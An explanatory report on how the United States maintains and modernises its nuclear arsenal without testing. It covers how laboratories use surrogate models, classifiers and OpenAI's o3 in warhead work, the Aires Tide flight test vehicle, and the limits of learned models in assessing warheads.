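# AI in nuclear weapons stewardship and force modernisation, and the expertise needed to judge its risks

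## How nuclear weapons are maintained, replaced and overseen

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then it has maintained its warheads through stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, experiment and inspection that replaces explosive tests. It is also carrying out force modernisation, which means replacing or upgrading nearly every missile, submarine, bomber and warhead in the arsenal, along with the warning and communication systems that connect them to the President. Both efforts use artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the weapons laboratories use AI to model how warheads age and to speed up warhead development, and the military already uses simpler forms of AI in early-warning sensors.

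### Why testing stopped

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about half the world's total. Designers used them to try out new warheads and to find faults in old ones. By 1992 the case for further testing had weakened. The Cold War was over, the military had no new warhead on order, and the Soviet Union had held no test since 1990. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, had closed in August 1991. Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill, allowed a small number of safety and reliability tests after that, and required testing to end in 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected to the clause but signed the bill. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the moratorium and never held the permitted tests.

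The 1996 date is still in the U.S. Code, whose *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* chapter bars underground tests after 30 September of that year unless a foreign state conducts one. India and Pakistan both did so in 1998, so on a plain reading the statutory bar has lapsed and only policy keeps the moratorium in place.

No treaty in force backs that policy. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the United States signed it, but the Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump ordered preparations for testing, which Russia's foreign ministry called a direct threat to the moratorium, according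 to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump accuses Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still describing a resumption of testing as something to prevent. The United States has the largest archive of test data and so the least to learn from new tests. Specialists cited in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that other countries would follow an American test with tests of their own and use them to catch up.

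### What replaced it

A modern warhead has two stages. In the first, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium shell, called the pit, until it fissions, and the energy released ignites the second. No laboratory experiment reproduces the whole sequence, so stewardship scientists study parts of it separately. In hydrodynamic tests, they implode a mock pit and photograph it with X-rays. In subcritical experiments, held underground in Nevada, they use real plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress pellets of fusion fuel to conditions otherwise found in stars and exploding weapons. Inspectors also take sample warheads apart to look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age.

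Computer codes combine these fragments to predict how a complete weapon would behave, and scientists check the codes against old test records. The assessment therefore relies heavily on computing. Congress recognised this when it required the Secretary of Energy to set "clear and specific criteria" for judging whether such science-based tools give enough certainty that the stockpile is safe and reliable.

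### The annual assessment

Each year a small group of people must tell the President whether the weapons still work. The process begins at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear explosives, and Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. Each director assesses the safety, reliability and performance of the weapon types their laboratory is responsible for. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear forces, also makes an assessment.

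Each laboratory director must appoint a red team, with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the findings. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, may also have weapons experts from outside the lead laboratory repeat the calculations independently, with access to all the underground test data.

The laboratory directors and the STRATCOM commander must report by 1 December to the secretary of their department and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior officials from the Defense and Energy departments. They must state whether any problem requires an underground test and, if so, which test and why nothing else would resolve the problem. Each laboratory director must also state how adequate the tools and methods behind the assessment are, including their cyber security. The two secretaries send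 all the reports, unaltered, to the President by 1 February with their own conclusions. The President forwards the reports and conclusions to Congress by 15 March. If the President does not, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees by the end of March.

The package is classified, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Rivalry between laboratories helps protect its honesty, as does the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* section, which forbids officials to punish or restrain a director or a Council member for giving a professional opinion. The statement on tools matters most for AI, because once a learned model contributes to an assessment, the director who signs that statement is also vouching for the model.

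### Who builds what

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, how NNSA and the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) divide the work. NNSA is responsible for the "nuclear explosive package", which consists of the plutonium core, the high explosives and the initiators. The Department of Defense develops whatever carries the warhead to its target. They design in tandem because each design constrains the other. A warhead has to fit its missile and survive the shaking and heat of flight, and a missile's range depends on the weight it carries. Near the end of the process, they hold joint flight tests, in which the military launches a faithful copy of the weapon without its fissile material.

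NNSA's half of this work is growing fast and the agency is under pressure to deliver sooner, so it has an obvious reason to want faster design tools. In April 2026 Williams (2026) told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on weapons production. It is running seven warhead programmes at once. It requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2027, 35 per cent more than Congress's regular appropriation for the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Congress has also told it to reach a capacity of 80 new pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. The defence law of December 2025 created a programme to develop new or modified weapons in five years instead of the usual 10 to 15, according to the Federation of American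 Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

### The modernisation programmes

Most of the figures below come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. "First capability" means the date when the military expects to have fielded enough of a system to use it.

| Programme | Replaces | Latest public cost | Dates |
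|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel land-based missile | Minuteman III | $140.9 billion (2024 estimate, under revision) | First flight 2027; first capability early 2030s; about 50 years' service |
| Columbia submarine (12 boats) | Ohio class | Close to its cap on cost per boat | Lead boat March 2029; first capability October 2030; service through 2084 |
| B-21 bomber | B-1 and B-2 | Air Force must now report costs to Congress every year | First flew November 2023 |
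| LRSO air-launched cruise missile | Air Launched Cruise Missile | About $16 billion, without the warhead | First capability November 2030 |
| SLCM-N sea-launched cruise missile | Nothing now in service | $15–20 billion (early estimate) | Limited deployment September 2032; first capability September 2034 |
| Warheads (seven programmes) | Older versions, in most cases | $27.4 billion requested for all NNSA weapons work, fiscal 2027 | First B61-13 bomb May 2025; first W80-4, for LRSO, fiscal 2027 |
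| Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | Over 200 components, many of them old | No single programme price | Piece by piece |

The LRSO figure is inferred from GAO's review, which puts the missile's software at $193.6 million, or 1.22 per cent of the acquisition cost. That implies a total just under $16 billion. The review has no entry for the B-21, much of which is secret. NC3 covers the systems for warning of attack, deciding on a response and sending orders. The Pentagon buys it as many separate projects, from missile-warning satellites to aircraft.

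The dates deserve some scepticism, especially Sentinel's. The Air Force first expected the missile to cost $77.7 billion and to be ready in 2029. By January 2024 the cost was projected to reach about $160 billion, largely because of the silos and launch centres, and the overrun triggered a mandatory review, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The Pentagon kept the programme but withdrew its approval for full development, which the Air Force hopes to regain by the end of 2026. In September new cost figures were still not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Columbia is doing better, though GAO found the lead boat at least 18 months behind its contract date in mid-2025. The shipbuilder plans to recover more than a year of the delay, but the Navy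 is keeping the later date until it sees steady improvement in the yards.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of the whole enterprise at $946 billion over ten years, a quarter more than the office's estimate of two years earlier. That total includes $129 billion for the cost growth such programmes usually have, according to ExchangeMonitor's *CBO report looks at escalating costs of U.S. nuclear forces* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists uses another common figure, at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. That is about $57 billion a year, compared with the budget office's $95 billion, but the two are not directly comparable because the budget office's figure includes running today's forces as well as buying new ones.

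The lifespan of the new systems and the amount of their software still unwritten matter most for AI. Programmers had completed only about 18 per cent of Sentinel's code at the time of GAO's review, and the total had barely risen since late 2024 while the team reworked its requirements. The missile's maker, Northrop Grumman, expects about 50 years of continuous duty and says that an open architecture will let the Air Force add new technology throughout, according to *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, a report by the Russian news agency Interfax. A missile that enters service in the early 2030s would therefore still be in service around 2080. Whoever approves an AI component for it will be making the first of many such decisions, because the software will change several times during the missile's life.

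### Three kinds of AI

People who discuss AI in nuclear weapons often use "AI" to mean quite different systems. It helps to ask what each system's inputs and outputs are.

A surrogate model estimates the output of a physics simulation from the same inputs, such as dimensions, temperatures and material properties. Suppose the simulation computes *y = f(x)*. A laboratory runs it for many values of *x*, then trains the surrogate, *g*, until *g(x)* is close to *f(x)* on those runs. The trained surrogate can produce a result in a fraction of a second, where the simulation might need hours or days on a supercomputer. Engineers can measure the gap between *g(x)* and *f(x)* on runs that they kept out of the training, but this doesn't test whether *f* itself matches a real warhead.

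A classifier sorts inputs into categories, so it might take an infrared satellite image or a radar return and output a label with a score, such as "missile launch, 0.93". Someone has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer real launches but produces more false alarms, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error. Testers can count the errors if they have enough labelled examples. They have enough for missile test launches, but none for a large nuclear attack on the United States, so they have to use simulated data for that.

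General-purpose models take in text, and usually images and computer code, and produce the same kinds of output. The most capable, called frontier models, come mostly from private companies. One model can summarise a report, write simulation code or suggest a shape for a component. This range makes it useful but also hard to test, because there is no *f(x)* against which to check most of its answers. It can also confabulate, or present something false as fact. When such a model is run as an agent, it writes a command, other software carries the command out, and the result goes back to the model as input. This loop repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. An agent can therefore take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. This kind of AI has already reached the weapons laboratories, where, Williams wrote, engineers used a commercial frontier model on classified computers to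 help design a flight-test vehicle.

These types of AI carry different risks. Confabulation, the first concern on the Federation of American Scientists' list for NC3, is a fault of generative models, whereas the AI now in early-warning sensors is simpler. A surrogate model can be badly wrong about a warhead, and a classifier can mistake a fire for a launch, but catching those errors requires different tests from catching an invented fact in a briefing.

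### The Nuclear Weapons Council

The Nuclear Weapons Council brings together senior Pentagon and Department of Energy officials to coordinate US nuclear weapons programmes. It keeps NNSA's warheads aligned with the missiles, submarines and aircraft that will carry them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo says the Council's members know nuclear policy, military operations and weapons production well, but none of them is there for their knowledge of AI. The memo proposes adding two of the Pentagon's technology offices to the Council, which raises the broader question of whether the Council is equipped to evaluate AI.

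## AI in warhead research, design and production

The weapons laboratories worked with machine learning for years before they had a chatbot. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory merged several small efforts into a project called Vidya, in which physicists and computer scientists adapt open-source software to speed up design work and inform decisions about the stockpile. The laboratory says the project aims, among other things, to learn from sparse data and build models that people can validate and explain. Data is permanently sparse in this field because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence (AI4ND) strategy* (2024) set a ten-year goal of delivering the most complex simulations "at speed", with learned models used alongside the existing physics codes.

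The Department of Energy's overview page, *AI*, distinguishes what the laboratories already do with AI from what they hope to do. It says surrogate models "are dramatically speeding up" simulations. This work includes digital twins, which are computer models of existing weapons that the laboratories use to predict ageing. NNSA "is exploring" AI for the whole path from new material to finished warhead, and the page says it "may be possible" to field new weapons much sooner.

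Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have demonstrated a system that inspects 3D-printed parts as they are made. The printer uses direct ink writing, in which a nozzle lays down fine strands of material layer by layer. A camera photographs each layer, and software measures the strands as the printer works. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that the demonstration included a production-scale part too large for an ordinary CT scanner. The laboratory doesn't identify the part, but a system like this could help inspectors at a weapons factory find a flaw before a part leaves the printer.

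The other project uses agents to design fuel capsules for laser fusion experiments. Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025) describe it as inverse design, which starts from the desired result and searches for a shape that produces it. One of the system's two agents proposes designs and the other simulates them on a supercomputer, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* reports that staff from all three weapons laboratories take part. A fusion capsule isn't a warhead, and scientists can test a promising one by firing lasers at it. The same loop of proposing, simulating and revising later produced the flight test vehicle that NNSA now presents as its main success with AI.

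### OpenAI's model on Venado

The general-purpose models arrived through an agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in January 2025. The company promised to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that Livermore and Sandia also use. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. On nuclear matters, the company wrote about reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances, but didn't explain whether it could refuse a use. Seventeen months later, NNSA announced that engineers had used the model to design hardware for weapons testing.

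In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Joshua Keating, who toured the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model runs entirely inside the laboratory, on a machine with no internet connection. A company team spent "the better part of a year" at Los Alamos installing it, according to Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*.

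Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had by then moved to a classified network. It named two subjects for the machine, plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats, and described the rest only as "other pressing national security research areas". Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so the laboratories must estimate how long a pit will stay usable. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, mentioned using AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how facilities run. These statements describe uses for AI but include no results. The laboratory also reported "hundreds of applications" of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, without saying how many concerned weapons.

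Keating's article describes daily use, in which scientists type questions from their desktop computers much as anyone uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hopes that AI will help find explosives that are less likely to go off when dropped, or parts that are cheaper and safer to make.

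Vox also describes the records of past nuclear tests as training data for AI, and quotes Grider on giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and blowing it up a thousand ways. Simulating a damaged weapon is a separate activity, done with physics codes that the laboratories had long before o3. Keating doesn't make clear whether models on Venado are trained on the test records, which would change their weights, or whether staff only show the records to a finished chatbot. A reviewer would need to know, because a model trained on the test archive would itself contain some of the country's most sensitive information.

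Earl Lawrence, the chief scientist of the same AI office, said that AI now does much of the routine work through which junior scientists used to learn their craft, so the laboratory must be "intentional" about training the next generation. In twenty years, those scientists will have to recognise wrong answers about warheads without ever having taken part in a nuclear test.

Moving Venado to a classified network also cut off the unclassified projects that had been using it. Los Alamos is therefore getting two more machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Keating expected them in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Each will run both conventional simulations and AI agents. Williams wants the agency to follow the commercial market more closely than that schedule suggests. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace,"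 he told an Amazon event, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He argued that cloud services help agencies keep pace with industry, as NNSA announced that it had authorised a classified cloud with Amazon.

### The Genesis Mission

Most of this work is now labelled as part of the Genesis Mission, a plan to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments, data and AI models into one platform. President Trump launched it in November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and put $320 million into the first round. By July 2026 it was a $5 billion programme, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*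 (Horwath, 2026).

The public project lists look civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and Livermore leads ten in fields from biology to quantum technology. These are among 297 first-year projects, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The weapons aims appear in a list of 26 "challenges" that the Department of Energy published in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Seven of them concern nuclear weapons and national security, by the count in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

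Some of the seven concern detecting attacks or tracing nuclear material, while others deal directly with the arsenal. AI would search decades of classified test results and old research, some of it still on paper and photographic film. It would help schedule and steer the Los Alamos experiments that take X-rays of mock materials as they implode. It would also assist with safety planning at hazardous factories, with the stated aim of "removing red tape", and ease the handover from weapon designers to the people who build the weapons.

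An expanded edition of the list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, sets the most ambitious target, which is to cut the development time of weapon components and whole systems, conventional and nuclear, "from years to months". AI agents would take over some of the slow steps. They would turn written requirements into simulation settings and build the mesh, the grid of small cells on which a simulation calculates. They would also suggest which experiments would yield the most information and sort the results so that experts see the important ones first. Engineers would monitor and steer the agents through software that records why each choice was made.

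These are sensible tasks to automate, and several are easy to check. An engineer can inspect a mesh, for example, and compare the settings with the requirements. Certification is harder to check, and the department wants AI to speed that up too, "while preserving the rigor and validation standards" that national security requires. But the document sets no test for whether that rigour has been preserved.

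The department plans a single automated process to design materials, test them and qualify them (show that they are fit for use in a weapon). The process would also invent and try out methods of purifying plutonium, cutting months of development to days. Sensors on the production line would catch faults as they occurred and so "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". The factory loses little by testing less if the sensors measure the same property as the old tests. But if a model infers that property from other measurements, its estimate replaces evidence that people used to collect directly, and someone has to show that the inference holds for the material in question.

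Outside specialists are less alarmed than one might expect. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers" and that people can therefore apply it to everything in weapons. His comparison fits surrogate models, which engineers can check against a physics code, better than general-purpose models. Lin also warned against treating AI as an oracle, particularly when judging whether an attack is under way. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, worries more about what faster science will produce. He would spend some of the Genesis money on cyber security and on countermeasures to dangerous discoveries.

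### Aires Tide

In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, which it called the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle, a cone-shaped shell full of sensors that measure the heat and vibration a weapon would encounter on its way to a target. It isn't a weapon and carries no nuclear material. Such vehicles normally cost $1–2 million each, according to Williams, and the laboratories have to fit their flights into the armed forces' crowded test schedule. A cheap vehicle of their own would ease both problems.

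The team began in October 2025, several weeks before the President signed the Genesis order. Williams described the process in his War on the Rocks article. Engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and the computer returned thousands of possible designs. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer, eliminated most of them. Engineers and the AI model then revised the remaining designs many times. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

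Sandia's project lead, Daniel Turner, described the middle of this process in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, which names the model as "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3. Turner's team connected the model to their simulation tools so that it could run them itself. If an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the payload in a certain place without heating up in flight, the model would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers previously set up each run by hand, which took most of their time.

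Venado ran the language model and El Capitan did the heavy calculation of heat flow and vibration, a division that suited the machines. Aerospace Testing International reported that El Capitan was ranked the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.742 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Vox credits Venado with about 10 exaflops, but that figure must refer to the less precise arithmetic that AI models use, because Venado ranks only 22nd in the world.

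Testing each candidate in a physics simulation before anyone built it was also good engineering practice. A language model can produce a plausible design that would fail, but with this check a bad suggestion wasted only computing time. The check doesn't help if the simulation doesn't match the real world, or if the model sets up the wrong simulation and nobody notices.

Accounts differ on how much of the vehicle the AI designed. Williams wrote that its "principal designer was another machine". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* states more specifically that the team used AI tools for the internal shape and structure, including sensor placement, and to improve resistance to heat and stress. That is a substantial share of the work, but engineers had already decided what the vehicle was for and what it had to withstand.

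The team then printed a carbon-fibre prototype in January 2026 and later a version in Inconel, a nickel-chromium alloy that tolerates great heat. For the metal version, the printer spread thin layers of powder, and eight lasers fused each layer. It made the body as seven nested pieces in a block about 18 inches high. Once separated and assembled, the pieces formed a cone 11 feet long.

The organisations that built Aires Tide made several claims about the savings:

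| What they compared | Claimed saving | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Seven times faster than traditional manufacturing | NNSA (2026) |
| Time to design, build and test | Five months instead of about two years | Sandia National Laboratories |
| Cost of the vehicle | 15 times cheaper than traditional methods | NNSA and Sandia National Laboratories |
| Cost of each flight test | Perhaps ten times cheaper | Williams |

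The figures don't quite agree. Two years is a little under five times as long as five months, not seven times. A fifteenfold saving on a $1–2 million vehicle implies a price of roughly $70,000 to $130,000, while Williams's tenfold saving implies $100,000 to $200,000 for each flight test. The two cost claims may cover different things. Neither NNSA's announcement nor Sandia's gives the costs behind the ratios, although Turner said the team has data for the comparison.

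A larger problem is that nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. Sandia credits printing the pieces together with a significant part of the saving, and the whole body took less than six days to print. A vehicle designed entirely by people might have been almost as cheap on the same machine. To find out, the laboratories could give the same specifications to a team without the AI model, let it use the same printer, and compare the hours, cost and performance. Turner also recalled that the hard part was getting several laboratories in different places to share their design files, not the AI or the engineering.

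### What the flights showed

After wind-tunnel tests, the team flew Aires Tide in May 2026 at Dugway Proving Ground, an army range in Utah. The five months that Sandia counts had ended in March, before these flights. A hydrogen balloon carried each vehicle to about 32,000 feet and released it. NNSA described "two successful flight tests". SIGNAL Media reported that both vehicles were smaller versions and that the team recovered one of them. Sandia says the one it dropped on 19 May was half-scale. The full-size cone went on display on the National Mall in Washington in June.

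The flights showed that the printed structure could survive a drop, stay stable and send back measurements of shock and vibration, but they couldn't show how it would cope with re-entry from space. An object falling from rest through a height *h* without air resistance reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fall of 32,000 feet, or about 9,750 metres, that is 437 metres a second, and air resistance makes the true speed lower. The warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres a second, so each kilogram carries more than 250 times as much kinetic energy, much of which turns into heat. The balloon drop is closer to the conditions of a falling bomb, though a real bomb would also have the speed of the aircraft that released it.

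The laboratories have other ways to study re-entry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes how engineers used a research rocket to measure the forces that make components vibrate on the way down, then compared the measurements with their models. A flight like this would be a much stronger test of an AI-designed vehicle. Sandia built Aires Tide as a "concept demonstrator and not for production", and Turner's team plans to use the May data to improve its designs.

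### From a test vehicle to a warhead

Williams acknowledges that Aires Tide isn't a weapon, but he calls it an archetype for building complex systems quickly. He wants the same speed for planned warhead upgrades and for new weapons tailored to particular missions. The *Genesis* challenges document sets the same goal for nuclear components. So far, the public evidence for this approach consists of a printed shell and two balloon drops.

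The biggest difference between the two tasks is how much designers can learn from testing. If an Aires Tide vehicle broke apart, the team would learn why, change the design and print another within weeks. Designers of a nuclear explosive package can't explode one to test it without breaking the testing moratorium. In Aires Tide, simulation narrowed the choice of designs and a flight followed. For a new warhead design, designers would also have to rely on simulation for much of the final judgement, and the old test records would help less the further the design strayed from those the United States has exploded.

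Design also accounts for only part of the time it takes to produce a warhead. NNSA has to make plutonium pits, qualify materials and run factories under strict safety rules, and the department names large metal castings and forgings as a key bottleneck. A model that finished the drawings in a week would not shorten those stages, though some of the other Genesis projects might if they work.

The method will probably carry over first to the parts that most resemble Aires Tide, such as brackets, housings and other non-nuclear structures. Engineers can shake, heat and fly these parts before anyone relies on them. When the Nuclear Weapons Council hears that AI has made development faster, it would do well to consider such parts separately from the nuclear package, and to ask which stage became shorter and what physical test confirmed the result.

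### Britain, France, China and Russia

The other four established nuclear powers have similar reasons to want these tools, because they too now depend heavily on simulation. Britain's last nuclear test was in 1991 and France's was in 1996. China's last acknowledged test was also in 1996, and Russia has acknowledged none since the Soviet Union's last in 1990.

Some of China's relevant expertise can be seen in open science. Han Wang, of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, was on the international team that won the 2020 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The institute belongs to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. The team trained a neural network to predict the forces between atoms, then used it to simulate more than 100 million atoms at once on Summit, a supercomputer owned by the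 US Department of Energy. This was ordinary materials research, but weapons scientists also need to predict how metals behave. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had repeatedly obtained Intel and Nvidia chips despite an American export ban dating from 1997. Such chips can run AI or conventional simulations, so we can't tell from the purchases which use the academy had in mind.

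Russia's main weapons laboratory is in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow. The National Centre for Physics and Mathematics, founded there in 2021, studies AI among other fields. France's atomic energy commission (CEA) designs the country's warheads and also does civilian AI research. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment can exchange classified warhead information with the American laboratories under a 1958 agreement, so Livermore and Los Alamos can legally share methods they develop with Britain.

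This kind of evidence shows skills, hardware and connections, but not whether any of the four has used a learned model to design or assess an actual warhead, or how its scientists would check such a model.

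## Whether learned models can stand in for physics calculations and tests

Engineers can't test a nuclear explosive package in a trial like the Aires Tide balloon drops, so they need another way to justify using a learned model in a warhead's assessment. Whether to rely on a surrogate's answers depends partly on how engineers train it and partly on how well the physics code behind it matches a real weapon.

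### How a surrogate learns, and where it goes wrong

A surrogate, *g*, is usually a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run the physics code, *f*, for *n* combinations of inputs, such as the thickness of a part or the timing of a shock wave. Software then changes the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce the average squared error, where *xᵢ* stands for the inputs of run *i*:

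*E* = (1/*n*) Σ [*g(xᵢ)* − *f(xᵢ)*]²

The surrogate is fast because it skips the intermediate physics. A simulation calculates the pressure, temperature and movement in every cell of its mesh at each time step, whereas the trained network goes from inputs to output in a single fixed series of multiplications and additions. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), the source of NNSA's ten-year goal for simulation, puts the gain at up to a thousandfold, with "only limited degradation in accuracy". The simulation runs used for training also take computing time, so a surrogate saves time overall only when engineers need far more answers than there were training runs.

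That accuracy holds near the training runs. Suppose a part performs better as its wall gets thinner, until the wall buckles at 2 millimetres and performance collapses. Engineers train a surrogate on walls between 3 and 6 millimetres thick, and its error is tiny on runs they kept back from the same range. If they then try a 1.5-millimetre wall, the surrogate will probably continue the trend and predict the best performance yet, because none of its training runs included buckling. The error figure doesn't reveal this problem because it covers only the 3 to 6 millimetre range. Warheads have similar thresholds. For example, the first stage has to release a minimum amount of energy to ignite the second, and below that minimum the weapon's total yield drops steeply.

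With many inputs, it is also hard to say which points are near the training data. A typical surrogate for Livermore's fusion experiments has eight inputs and needs about 30,000 training runs, according to Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. A regular grid with just four values for each input would take 4⁸, or 65,536, runs. Most of the input space therefore lies between training runs, where the surrogate does well only if the output changes smoothly. Beyond the sampled region, engineers can learn the surrogate's error only by running the physics code again. There is often enough computing time for a few such runs, and they are the obvious check before anyone acts on a surprising result.

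### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking that its predictions match the real world for the use intended. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction could be from the truth, and why. People often blur these terms, and surrogates make the confusion worse because there are now two gaps to measure. If *r(x)* is what a real weapon would do, then:

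*g(x)* − *r(x)* = [*g(x)* − *f(x)*] + [*f(x)* − *r(x)*]

A surrogate, a learned model that stands in for a physics code, can differ from the code it imitates, and the code can differ from the real warhead. Engineers can measure the first difference with spare computing time, but the second only by experiment. A laboratory that reports a surrogate as "99.9 per cent accurate" has probably measured only the first, and the surrogate could still be 20 per cent wrong about the warhead.

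The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter from a 2009 review of how the laboratories assess warheads, explains why it is so hard to make the codes match reality. Scientists had modelled some physical processes only crudely and others not at all. Even the largest supercomputers couldn't run the best physics models in enough detail, and there was little experimental data to compare with the results. To make up for what they didn't understand, the laboratories adjusted four numbers in the code, called "knobs", until it reproduced important features of past nuclear tests. The committee said these knobs represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of how a nuclear weapon explodes.

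Computers have become far faster since 2009, but the archive of American nuclear tests has not grown. If a surrogate model is trained on simulation runs that all use the same settings for the adjustable parameters, its predictions will reflect those settings, even for designs that need different ones.

The committee also saw no clear way to judge how close a new problem is to past tests, or whether the error would be similar, without relying heavily on experts. Engineers can measure how much a surrogate's results differ from those of its code, but they have to use judgement to decide how far a new design is from the old tests.

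### Margins and uncertainties

The three laboratories adopted quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) in 2001 to help with the annual assessment, according to the National Academies. The margin, *M*, is the distance between a weapon's predicted performance and the minimum it needs, and *U* is the uncertainty in that distance. Analysts divide *M* by *U*, and a higher ratio means more confidence. In *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a primer for newcomers at Livermore, Raboin (2013) treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence. Confidence is lower when the ratio is below 2, and Raboin recommends that analysts then examine both numbers in more detail.

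Independent errors partly cancel, so Raboin combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

*U* = √(*U₁*² + *U₂*² + …)

Suppose a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy. The physics code predicts 130, with an uncertainty of 15, so *M/U* is 30/15, or 2. Engineers then replace the code with a surrogate that has an independent error of 12. The uncertainty rises to √(15² + 12²), or about 19, and the ratio falls to 1.6. If the surrogate also predicts 20 units too high for this component and nobody has noticed, the best estimate should have been 110, which leaves a margin of 10 and a ratio of about 0.5.

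| Case | *M* | *U* | *M/U* | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics code | 30 | 15 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Surrogate, with its error counted | 30 | 19 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Surrogate with an undetected bias of 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.5 | 30% |

The percentages assume that errors follow a normal distribution and that *U* is one standard deviation. In the biased case, the engineers would still report a ratio of 1.6 and a 6 per cent risk, because they wouldn't know about the bias. The surrogate's ordinary scatter had a smaller effect, and the calculation included it.

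Even the ratio of 1.6 holds only if the surrogate's error is independent of the others. If the errors push in the same direction, the uncertainties have to be added directly, which gives 27 and a ratio of 1.1. The National Academies' illustration adds uncertainties this way. Their committee also found that the laboratories had no shared rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. Moving from one to two would halve every ratio without changing any weapon, so a ratio means little to an official who doesn't know which rule the analysts used.

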